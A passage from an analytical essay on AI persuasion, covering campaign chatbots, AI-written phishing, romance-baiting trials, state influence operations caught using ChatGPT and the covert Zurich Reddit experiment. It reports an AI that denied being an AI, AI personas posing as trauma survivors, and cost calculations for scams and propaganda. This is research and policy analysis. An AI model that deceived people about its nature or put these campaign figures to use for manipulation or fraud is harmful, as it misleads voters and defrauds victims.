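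A campaign can get around this by choosing when to talk to voters. Elections have a fixed date, and the effect of a conversation on the last weekend has only a day or two to fade. The Canadian experiment shows that chatbots can still move people by about 10 points in the final week. Lasting changes, such as lower public trust in vaccines, are harder to achieve because someone would have to keep returning to the same people. Fraud is easiest, since the effect only has to last until the victim pays.

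### When both sides have a chatbot

Most political persuasion is met by persuasion from the other side. Suppose two campaigns, A and B, each hold 200,000 conversations, and every 100 conversations win 5 net supporters. Each campaign gains 10,000 people from the other, so the result doesn't change. The table shows what happens if one side is better equipped.

| Situation | A wins over | B wins over | Net gain for A |
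|---|---|---|---|
| Equal campaigns | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| B can afford only 50,000 conversations | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Both use the same model, but it wins only 4 per 100 when it argues for B | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| The company that owns the model won't let it argue for B | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Hackenburg and colleagues discuss both kinds of imbalance. Rich companies, campaigns and governments may get the best systems first. Even if everyone has equal access, the companies that build the models can favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. That would give power to those companies instead of the people using the models. The researchers also say cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals.

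Chatbots can tilt public opinion without anyone intending it. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved opposing voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot by 2.3 at most. If the electorate had been split evenly between the two candidates and everyone had talked to the other side's chatbot, average opinion would have moved (3.9 − 2.3) ÷ 2 = 0.8 points towards Harris.

Two equal campaigns cancel out only if they reach similar people at similar times. If each wins over 10,000 voters, but campaign A does so a month before the election and loses half of them by election day, while campaign B does so on the final weekend and keeps them all, B finishes 5,000 people ahead. Some persuaders have no organised opponent. An industry seeking an obscure tax break, for example, may be the only party with a reason to talk to the public about it.

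Even if the two campaigns cancelled each other out exactly, they would still spread millions of dubious claims. AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation in the 2026 experiments, so 400,000 conversations would contain about 15 million. In the 2025 experiments, 19% of claims were not rated accurate. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 15 million would be dubious. Neither campaign could safely stop, because if only one did, it would lose 10,000 supporters.

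### A warning works better than a label

People may learn to resist AI persuasion, as many have learned to ignore online adverts. Labelling AI as AI, which would be the simplest way to help them, doesn't seem to work. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labels have not made AI-generated messages less persuasive. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew they were talking to AI and still changed their minds.

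Telling people what the AI may be trying to do works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one side of an issue selectively. Participants then talked to a model that usually argued against their initial opinion, GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and Grok 4.5 in the second.

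Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points toward the model's side. The warning reduced attitude change by about 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would take made no significant difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 48%. The experiments had no group without a persuasive conversation, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time. Since the models mostly argued against people's initial views, this drift would look like persuasion. A warning can't prevent drift, so it may have removed more than half of the change the model caused.

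The researchers showed the warning right before the conversation and measured its effect right after. Nobody knows whether people would still pay attention to it after seeing it many times. A campaign has no reason to warn people about its own chatbot unless the law requires it, and a covert operation would ignore such a law. A warning at school or in the news would reach more people, but probably with less effect. If a warning halved the effect of every conversation, a campaign could make up for it by holding twice as many, if it could find enough people.

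### What it would take to swing an election

Suppose a campaign wants 10,000 net supporters. If every 100 conversations win 5 net supporters, it needs 200,000 conversations. If 1.7% of people respond to a text, starting that many conversations takes about 12 million texts. These totals depend heavily on which experiment the campaign resembles.

| Evidence | Supporters won per 100 conversations | Conversations for 10,000 supporters | Texts needed |
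|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian and Polish elections, straight afterwards | 10 | 100,000 | 6 million |
| US policy on college fees, a month later | 5 | 200,000 | 12 million |
| US presidential election, straight afterwards | 4 | 250,000 | 15 million |
| US presidential election, a month later | 1.3 | 750,000 | 44 million |

The election figures come from Rand's estimate that about one participant in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the US, switched to the chatbot's candidate when asked how they would vote. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, describe these people as moving from not supporting the candidate to supporting them. The last row assumes this switching fades as much as the attitude shifts did. All the election rows are generous, because they count everyone who replies as a possible convert and attribute every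 switch to the chatbot. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, says the chatbots made people feel warmer towards the other candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

The 2020 election in Arizona shows how these numbers would apply to a close race. Joe Biden won the state by 10,457 votes, out of about 4.3 million registered voters. One text to every voter would have started about 73,000 conversations. If half the people who replied had already supported the campaign's candidate and 4% of the others had switched, the campaign would have gained about 1,500 voters. Each switch from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would have moved by about 2,900.

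That is over a quarter of what it would have taken to reverse Arizona's result, and more than five times the 537 votes that decided Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. So ordinary conversations can change who wins, but only in a very close election where the other side isn't using the same tools. In a state that a candidate wins by 5 points, no plausible number of texts would be enough.

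### What the 2026 midterms can and can't tell us

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted less than $50,000 of spending on adverts made with AI in the 2024 cycle. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 such adverts by early September 2026. By the election, spending had passed $187 million on nearly 300 adverts. UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* reports that more than 90% of the money came from Republican candidates and groups supporting them. The true total is probably higher, since many adverts carry no AI label.

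Tadepalli argues that all this money bought very little persuasion. He writes that the campaigns acknowledged that AI adverts weren't very effective, and he considers the response to chatbot texts far from powerful. His main argument is that if AI messages were changing minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans, who sent most of them. The polls would have missed part of that swing, so Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

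This is decent evidence against an enormous effect. If AI adverts could move the whole electorate by 10 points, Republicans would hardly have lost so badly after buying nearly all of them. But polling errors can't reveal the smaller effects that matter here. In a state with 3 million voters, winning 10,000 people over from the other side changes the margin by 20,000 votes, or about two thirds of a point, which a four-point polling error could easily hide. Polls would also have picked up any persuasion that happened before they were taken, so the test covers only the last days of the campaign. And nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts.

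Adverts are also poor evidence about conversations. AI mainly made them cheaper to produce. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports the campaign ad maker Fred Davis's estimate that a scene which once cost $2 million to film now costs $200,000 to generate. The viewer still sees a fixed video that can't answer an objection or produce another 30 facts when the first few fail to convince. Most of the $187 million would presumably have gone on ordinary adverts if AI hadn't existed, so AI adverts should be compared with filmed ones rather than with no adverts at all. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on how people vote at less than one percentage point, which would be hard to see in an election result whether the adverts were filmed or generated.

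Some of these adverts may even have lost their sponsors votes. In one, James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appears to make comments he never made. *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (UA.News, 2026) reports an AAPC Foundation survey in which 95% of respondents considered it unacceptable to create a video of an opponent saying something they hadn't said. The article also cites New York University's Center for Technology Policy, which suggests that AI adverts are probably better at mobilising voters or raising money than at changing which candidate people choose. If so, the adverts could have been worth buying even if they changed nobody's choice of candidate.

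Tadepalli's reasoning would give the opposite answer for chatbots. Ace Parsi and Vector Political, whose chatbots texted voters, were both on the Democratic side, and it was Democrats who beat their polls. This isn't good evidence that the chatbots worked, either. If 5 in every 100 conversations won a supporter, Vector's 35,000 conversations would have won about 1,750 supporters across several races, which is far too few to affect a national pattern.

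Only a randomised trial could show whether such conversations changed votes. It would be much easier to randomise the people who reply to a campaign's texts than to randomise who gets texted. Half of those who reply would get a persuasive chatbot, and the other half would get one that only answers practical questions about voting. About 1,600 survey answers from each group would be enough to detect a 5-point effect. Vector would have had enough conversations for this if about one person in eleven had answered a survey afterwards. Texting a random half of the voters instead would make the trial far too expensive. If 1.7% of them responded, a 5-point effect on those who did would raise support among everyone texted by only 0.085 percentage points, and detecting that reliably would take survey answers from more than 5 million people in each half.

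## Which harms need only a few people to be persuaded?

A political campaign needs thousands of people to change their minds, and most of those it contacts never reply. A fraudster can make a living from the same poor response. Suppose someone messages a million people, 1% of them reply and get talking, and 1% of those end up paying:

> 1,000,000 contacts × 1% who engage × 1% who pay = 100 victims

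A scam can do serious harm without detectably changing average opinion. Suppose a scammer messages a million people, holds conversations with 10,000 of them, and takes the savings of 100. Even if every victim's trust in the sender rose from 0 to 100 on a 100-point scale, the average across the million would rise by only 0.01 points, which no survey could detect. If a political campaign held 10,000 conversations and won 5 supporters per 100, it would gain 500 people, enough to matter only in an extremely close race.

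### The average and the extreme

Fraud and incitement to violence can cause harm when only a few people are persuaded. Each fraud victim adds to the harm, however few others are deceived, and one attacker may be enough for violence. Elections and vaccination programmes depend instead on how far a whole population shifts. A few hundred extra vaccine refusals across a country hardly affect the spread of a disease, whereas a drop of several percentage points in uptake can start an outbreak.

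Experiments on attitudes are little help in studying harms of this second kind, because they measure average effects. If a chatbot could talk one person in 10,000 into something terrible, a study with 5,000 participants would have about a 60% chance of including no such person. Researchers also couldn't ethically test whether a chatbot can incite violence. Fraud is easier to study, because an experimenter can ask people to do something harmless instead of paying, and several organisations count the losses.

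### Why silence and saturation matter less

A fraudster can profit despite a low response rate as long as finding a victim costs less than the victim pays. At the 3 cents per text and 5 cents per conversation assumed for political campaigns, the million messages and 10,000 conversations would cost $30,500, or $305 per victim. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, puts the median loss per scam at $500 and the mean at $5,578. At the mean loss, a hundred victims would pay about $558,000, while a political campaign spending the same $30,500 would gain 100 votes.

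The invented response rate is also plausible. Gallup found that 41% of adults face an attempted scam at least once a day, or roughly 38 billion attempts a year. An estimated 15.1 million adults, or 6%, lost money in 2025. Fraud is therefore profitable even when at most one in 2,500 attempts succeeds.

Those figures also show that fraud can still work when almost everyone knows about it. Americans have heard about scams constantly, and 98% told Gallup that scams are a threat. In a survey of 3,110 US adults for the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), 86% were confident they could recognise a scam, yet 43% had interacted with a scammer in the past year and 9% had lost money or data. A warning that protects nine people in ten would ruin a campaign that needs to persuade a majority, but a fraudster could still deceive the rest.

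It also matters less if a scam's persuasive effect fades, since nearly two thirds of victims pay within 24 hours of first contact, according to PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026). No rival campaign is trying to win the victim back, although a bank or a suspicious relative may step in.

Saturation still limits fraud somewhat, because fraudsters compete for a limited number of susceptible people and can't take more from someone who has already lost everything. Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing* reports that many consumers now hesitate to respond even to genuine fraud alerts from their banks. This suspicion stops some scams but also makes it harder for banks to warn customers in time.

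### AI-written phishing works about as well as human-written phishing

The best-known controlled test compared four kinds of phishing email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, to receive one of the four kinds. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know the study was about phishing.

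| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for AI could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. So the trial shows that AI's emails did far better than an ordinary phishing email, but it can't show that they matched the experts' exactly. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) also reports, from a larger experiment across roughly 9,000 university employees, that AI-written emails were as effective as those by the university's communications professionals, and sometimes more so.

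People don't always click this often. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked. The study had no human-written emails for comparison. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, includes one on 7,225 undergraduates. On average, 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration. The story an email tells can therefore affect the click rate more than whether a person or an AI wrote it.

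AI makes phishing more profitable mainly by lowering its cost. Heiding and colleagues spent about 4 cents per email on AI, while researching and writing each email by hand took them about 34 minutes. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, averaging $136. Each email would then bring in about $1.70, whether an AI or an expert wrote it. Half an hour of an expert's time costs $2.73 even at the average Russian wage, so emails written by an expert would lose money, while those written by AI would each make a profit of over $1.50.

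But this calculation includes half an hour of expert work per target, and in the trial the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. Spread over 25 people, that half hour costs about 11 cents per person, which makes the expert as profitable as the AI. Heiding and colleagues reply that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied audience, which is probably right. The 2.35% is also an assumption borrowed from legitimate marketing, and nobody in these trials measured how many clicks end in a theft.

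Studies that ask people to judge emails are even weaker evidence. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written emails, especially well-personalised ones, as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people whether they would open a link, and cautions that cheaper messages aren't necessarily convincing.

### A week with a human and an AI

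Large frauds usually take more than one email. In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks becoming a victim's friend or partner and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending.

For seven days, 22 people texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both were human, but one was an AI. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 10 participants (46%), and the human partners persuaded 4 (18%). Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

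The AI wrote short, casual texts and didn't reply instantly. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, similar limits eliminated AI's lead over coached debaters because it could no longer present as many facts. A friendship doesn't depend on facts, and here participants praised the AI as a good listener, with one calling it "almost addictive".

The result also complicates the finding that people trust an AI less after catching it misleading them. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and people accepted its excuses. Some asked whether it was an AI and believed its denial. The signs were detectable, since 20 of the 22 people correctly identified the AI after the researchers revealed that one partner had been one.

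The comparison with real fraudsters is loose, however. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who took part as part of their job. Someone who has run scams for months, under threat of violence, might do much better. The two sides also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may explain some of the gap. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and the rest were told to keep talking, unlike real targets. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone $50,000.

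So the experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, but weaker evidence that it does this better than a professional scammer. The argument about lay-level persuasion depends only on the first claim.

### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. It received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% in a year, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, and found 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses.

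| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (such as a fake request from the boss to wire money) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
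| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The 4.3% probably greatly underestimates how often fraudsters use AI, because it depends on victims noticing, and the FBI thinks that many don't. A victim who spent two months texting a stranger has no way to know whether ChatGPT polished the messages. In Gallup's survey, 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake (a fake video, image or voice), as far as the victims could tell.

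Even 4.3% could overstate the harm AI causes, though. A loss counts as AI-related if AI played some part in it, and many of those victims might have lost the same money to a human with a script. Nobody has compared similar fraud operations with and without AI, so we don't know how much it added.

Estimates of total losses also vary so much that a modest effect of AI would be invisible:

- The US consumer protection agency, the FTC, received reports of about $16 billion in fraud losses in 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024.
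- Gallup's survey implies at least $68 billion, because most victims never tell a federal agency.
- The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's figures to allow for unreported crime. Its $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud is about the same 4.3% share, so it adds no new evidence about AI.
- Javelin, a research firm whose figures Biometric Update reports, found that scam losses fell by 45%, from $19.5 billion to $10.7 billion.

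Javelin attributes the fall to more scammers now stealing information first and using it later. That may be right, but the sources differ on whether losses rose or fell.

### Cheap labour and blocked payments

One reply to the fraud version of the argument is that fraudsters already have cheap workers to talk to targets. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built up their trust. A chatbot could do these jobs, but insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

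Romance-baiting takes weeks of messages, and the gangs pay their workers little or nothing, so switching to AI may not save them much, even though a short AI conversation costs only about 5 cents. Gressel and colleagues, whose interviews ended in 2025, expect falling AI prices and police raids on the compounds to make the switch more attractive. If the gangs do switch, the first effect might be fewer trafficked workers rather than more victims.

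Another reply is that talking is only part of the work. The remaining 13% of the staff ran the operation, extracted the money, laundered it and maintained the fake investment sites. The gangs left the final extraction to their most skilled people, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of preparation. If chatbots tripled the number of victims who were ready to invest, these specialists would have to handle three times as many. The operation could train more specialists, but not as quickly as it could add chatbots.

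Banks also stop some scams after the victim has been persuaded. One of the people who clicked in the trial with older volunteers, a retired doctor of 85, had recently fallen for a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. Cryptocurrency helps criminals avoid such checks, which may be why complaints involving it made up $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI, more than half. Even so, the FTC found that bank payments accounted for the largest total losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. In two thirds of the scams in Gallup's survey, the victim recovered none of the money.

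Payment checks reduce the number of thefts but don't limit how many a fraudster can commit. In the example with a million messages, a bank that stopped half the payments would cut the number of victims from 100 to 50, and the fraudster could get back to 100 by messaging two million people. But each successful theft would cost the fraudster $610 instead of $305. A scam that takes the median $500 would lose money, while one that takes the mean $5,578 would still be very profitable. Checks therefore do most to discourage small, indiscriminate scams. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange can also stop many thefts at once by closing an account that hundreds of victims are paying into.

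### More victims or fewer staff?

The evidence doesn't show that AI has increased the number of fraud victims. Losses reported to the FBI grew faster before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 than after. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, and then by about 27% a year to 2025. Many things changed during the pandemic, so the slower growth since then doesn't rule out an effect from AI, but the rising total doesn't prove one either.

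Most of the growth also comes from larger losses rather than more complaints. Between 2020 and 2025, complaints to the FBI rose by 27%, while the average loss per complaint roughly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,699. An FTC official attributed part of the recent rise to a sharp increase in people losing $100,000 or more. Most of Claude's lead in the charity experiment similarly came from larger gifts. AI could have contributed to the larger losses by making scammers more convincing to the people they already reach, but the growth of cryptocurrency investment fraud explains them at least as well.

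All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, improve their tone and draft replies. The researchers did not find that AI was replacing many staff. A few operations were testing whether one worker could use AI to chat with several victims at once, but none had handed the whole trust-building stage to a machine.

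This kind of use is most likely to add victims through translation. With ChatGPT, a worker who speaks only Chinese can write fluent Spanish, Arabic or Portuguese, and reach people nobody in the compound could talk to before. If AI is adding victims, the clearest sign should be that more people who speak languages few scam workers know are targeted by romance-baiting, an increase that American loss figures would mostly not show.

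## What does an influence operation need besides persuasive text?

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to change the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. It divides labour much as the scam gangs do. Most of what it needs besides persuasive text requires agency, which has to come from staff or reliable AI agents. An AI that could only write might therefore add little.

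Fake accounts have to last long enough to gain followers, and platforms keep finding new ways to expose them. One Iranian operation invented an American freelance writer named Ervin B. Hoskins. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), X showed that his account connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram showed that his account there was based in Iran.

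An influence operation also needs people to see its posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that when Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Timing matters too. The Iranian operation published more articles after the US and Iran went to war in 2026, when editors presumably wanted them.

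An influence operation also needs consistent personas and claims that survive checking. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how accounts in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself a community of experts in Israel. One article on its website called Germany's traffic light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and one about migration carried the name and photo of an Australian food chemist. The site also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

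Finally, operators need to know what works. Measuring persuasion properly requires a control group, which is hard to arrange in secret, and the people who report the results often have a reason to inflate them. For example, CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in their target countries that they could take credit for.

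A language model can prevent mistakes like "Svetofor". But building a following, reacting to the news within hours and finding out what worked are long tasks with many steps.

### Why a model that usually fails can still save money

If a person checks every draft before it goes out, a propagandist can use a very unreliable model. Suppose that writing a post takes five minutes and reviewing a machine's draft takes one. If a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the reviewer has to read 1 ÷ *p* drafts on average to find a good one. Machine drafts save labour when this takes less than five minutes:

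> 1 ÷ *p* < 5, which means *p* > 1/5

| Share of drafts that are usable | Minutes of review per usable post | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | None (it takes twice as long) |
| 20% | 5 | None (break-even) |
| 25% | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | 60% |
| 100% | 1 | 80% |

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out the general version. If reviewing is α times as fast as writing, the break-even point is:

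> *p* > 1 ÷ α + (cost of generating one draft ÷ cost of writing one post by hand)

Musser sampled 10,000 combinations of plausible values for wages, output and reviewing speed. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, based mostly on press reports about Russian "troll farms". Reviewing speed ranged from 2 to 10 times writing speed. On average, machine drafts saved money once 25% of them were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%.

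The threshold is higher than one in five partly because slow reviewing raises it more than fast reviewing lowers it. At the midpoint of the range, where reviewing is six times as fast, 1 ÷ α is 17%, but the average of 1 ÷ α over the whole range is about 20%. The cost of running the model adds roughly 4 points, and would add less at today's prices.

The speed of reviewing is the weakest of these inputs. Nobody had timed propagandists, so Musser took the range from studies of programmers using AI coding assistants. That range causes most of the uncertainty in the threshold. The calculation also covers only short social media posts, treats every post as equally hard to write, and ignores any improvement in quality.

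Musser estimated that a model whose drafts were usable 75% of the time would save a campaign of 10 million posts about $3 million, or two thirds of its writing costs, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Models that out-argue champion debaters can surely write a usable post more than a quarter of the time, at least when they don't refuse, so it seems settled that machine drafts save money.

However, the saving applies only to the writing. Musser points out that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. If writing makes up 40% of an operation's budget, cutting its cost by two thirds saves 27% of the total, and even free text would save only 40%.

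### One bad post can expose the whole network

Musser's model also includes the risk that an AI company catches the propagandist, but it sets the loss at only half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. That is a reasonable estimate for opening a new ChatGPT account. Losing a network of personas that took a year to build would set an operation back much further, and a single careless post can be enough to lose it.

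The calculation changes once it includes this risk:

> minutes per post = writing or reviewing + chance that the post exposes the network × minutes needed to rebuild it

Suppose rebuilding the network takes 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes. If one machine-written post in 10,000 gets past the reviewer and exposes the network, the risk adds an average of 6 minutes of work per post. With half the drafts usable, each post then takes 2 + 6 = 8 minutes, more than the 5 minutes it takes to write one by hand.

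Human writers also give themselves away. If they do it half as often, their posts take 5 + 3 = 8 minutes, and the two methods take the same time. It isn't obvious that people are more careful than language models. Musser notes that investigators have often recognised fake accounts by their repeated text and clumsy translations, which models mostly avoid.

A covert network therefore fails the way an agent fails at a long task, because a single post can expose the rest, and the risk grows with every post. If each post has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing the network, the network has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 posts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 50,000.

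AI has already caused such mistakes. In 2024, operators accidentally posted messages from OpenAI's models that revealed that their text was machine-made, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*. AI-generated social media posts also led OpenAI's investigation to the Burke Institute.

Musser points out that a government trying only to distract people from a subject can flood discussion of it with unreviewed text, since the quality of each post doesn't matter. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may even welcome exposure, because it makes people doubt genuine voices as well.

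Live conversations are harder to review than posts. One person would need 40 years to hold the 200,000 conversations in the earlier example. If a chatbot writes seven replies in each and a person spends a minute checking every reply, the review takes about 23,000 hours, or nearly 12 working years. That is much less than 40 years, but far more labor than an unsupervised chatbot would need. The operator could instead leave most replies unchecked, or have a second model check them, as one American campaign firm does, but both options require trusting an AI to work without supervision.

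### What the Russians and Iranians used ChatGPT for

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, is the best recent test of these ideas. It covers a Russian operation that OpenAI named Dark Clark and an Iranian one it named Bogus Bylines.

The Russians ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which posed as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. They hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for. These employees interviewed experts and wrote much of its website, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

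According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, compared this to the shortcuts many office workers take with AI, and said it helped get the operatives caught.

One of these reports describes how the operators impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, and Polish media picked it up. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who said they supported Bandera from entering Poland. The deception worked because the operators chose a symbol that Poles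 already cared about and got real schools to act. Both were harder than writing the letters to the schools, which a chatbot could have done.

The Iranian operation relied more on AI's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and draft pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Linvill thinks AI did more than save work here, because a few years ago Iranian operators would have struggled to write English that such outlets would accept.

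The same operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone liked, viewed or answered. The comments covered the same broad subject as the articles, but they had no existing audience. The articles reached readers because editors had already gathered one.

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains that a rating of 1 means an operation stays within a single community or platform, while a 6 means it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives separate ratings for the two halves of the Iranian operation.

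| Operation | What it spread | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five operations that OpenAI reported in May 2024 | Mostly posts and comments | 2 at most |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting a supposed research institute | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Social media comments | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Articles under invented names | 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Fake leaks, staged events and a front institute | 5 |

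An earlier Chinese operation fits the pattern. It placed long articles criticising the US in Latin American media, perhaps by paying for them, and OpenAI rated this a 4. The operation's social media posts attacking a Chinese dissident got very little response.

These ratings are partly a product of the scale, which counts an article in a real news outlet as a breakout however few people read it. They also measure how far a message spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The Polish politician probably needed little persuading. Nobody has measured a persuasive effect for any of these operations. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats their influence on public opinion as an open question, even though AI can increase the quantity and quality of propaganda.

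Tadepalli calls such operations "hilariously ineffective". His figures come from OpenAI's first report of this kind, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). It found that using OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI disrupts threat actors that were using its AI models*, OpenAI summed up the period as "evolution, not revolution". Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with their main problem, distribution.

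That evidence was out of date when Tadepalli published his essay in November 2026, a month after OpenAI rated an operation 5. His conclusion still fits AI-written comments fairly well, since they did as badly in 2026 as in 2024. The operations that spread further did so with front organisations, editors and unwitting employees. OpenAI found it striking how closely they resembled complex operations from before AI.

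### The Reddit experiment

AI comments can persuade people when the other inputs are in place. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. Users there post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to comments that succeed. The AI's comments earned more than 100 deltas. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI's success rate was three to six times that of human commenters.

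The experiment was a serious ethical failure. None of the forum's users had agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The AI posed as a rape survivor, as a trauma counsellor and as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version, another model guessed personal details, such as age and political views, from a user's past posts, and the AI tailored its arguments to them. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers then gave up their plan to publish.

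Because of the withdrawal, the three-to-six-fold figure comes from an unfinished draft. It also compares the AI with whoever else commented, rather than with people randomly assigned to the same posts. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind, and some people may have given one out of sympathy for an experience the AI had invented.

Even so, the experiment shows what an AI persuader can do with help. The forum provided an audience that wanted to hear counterarguments, cues for when to reply, and a measure of the results. Few places on the internet are as welcoming to strangers who want to change people's minds. The researchers ran the accounts and said they had checked every comment by hand before posting it. At a minute each, 1,700 comments take about 28 hours to check, which a small team can easily manage, but a million would take one person more than eight years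 of full-time work.

### Could AI agents do the rest?

Schroeder and colleagues accept that earlier operations ran into these limits, but they think the cause was reliance on human labour, and they expect AI agents to remove the limits.

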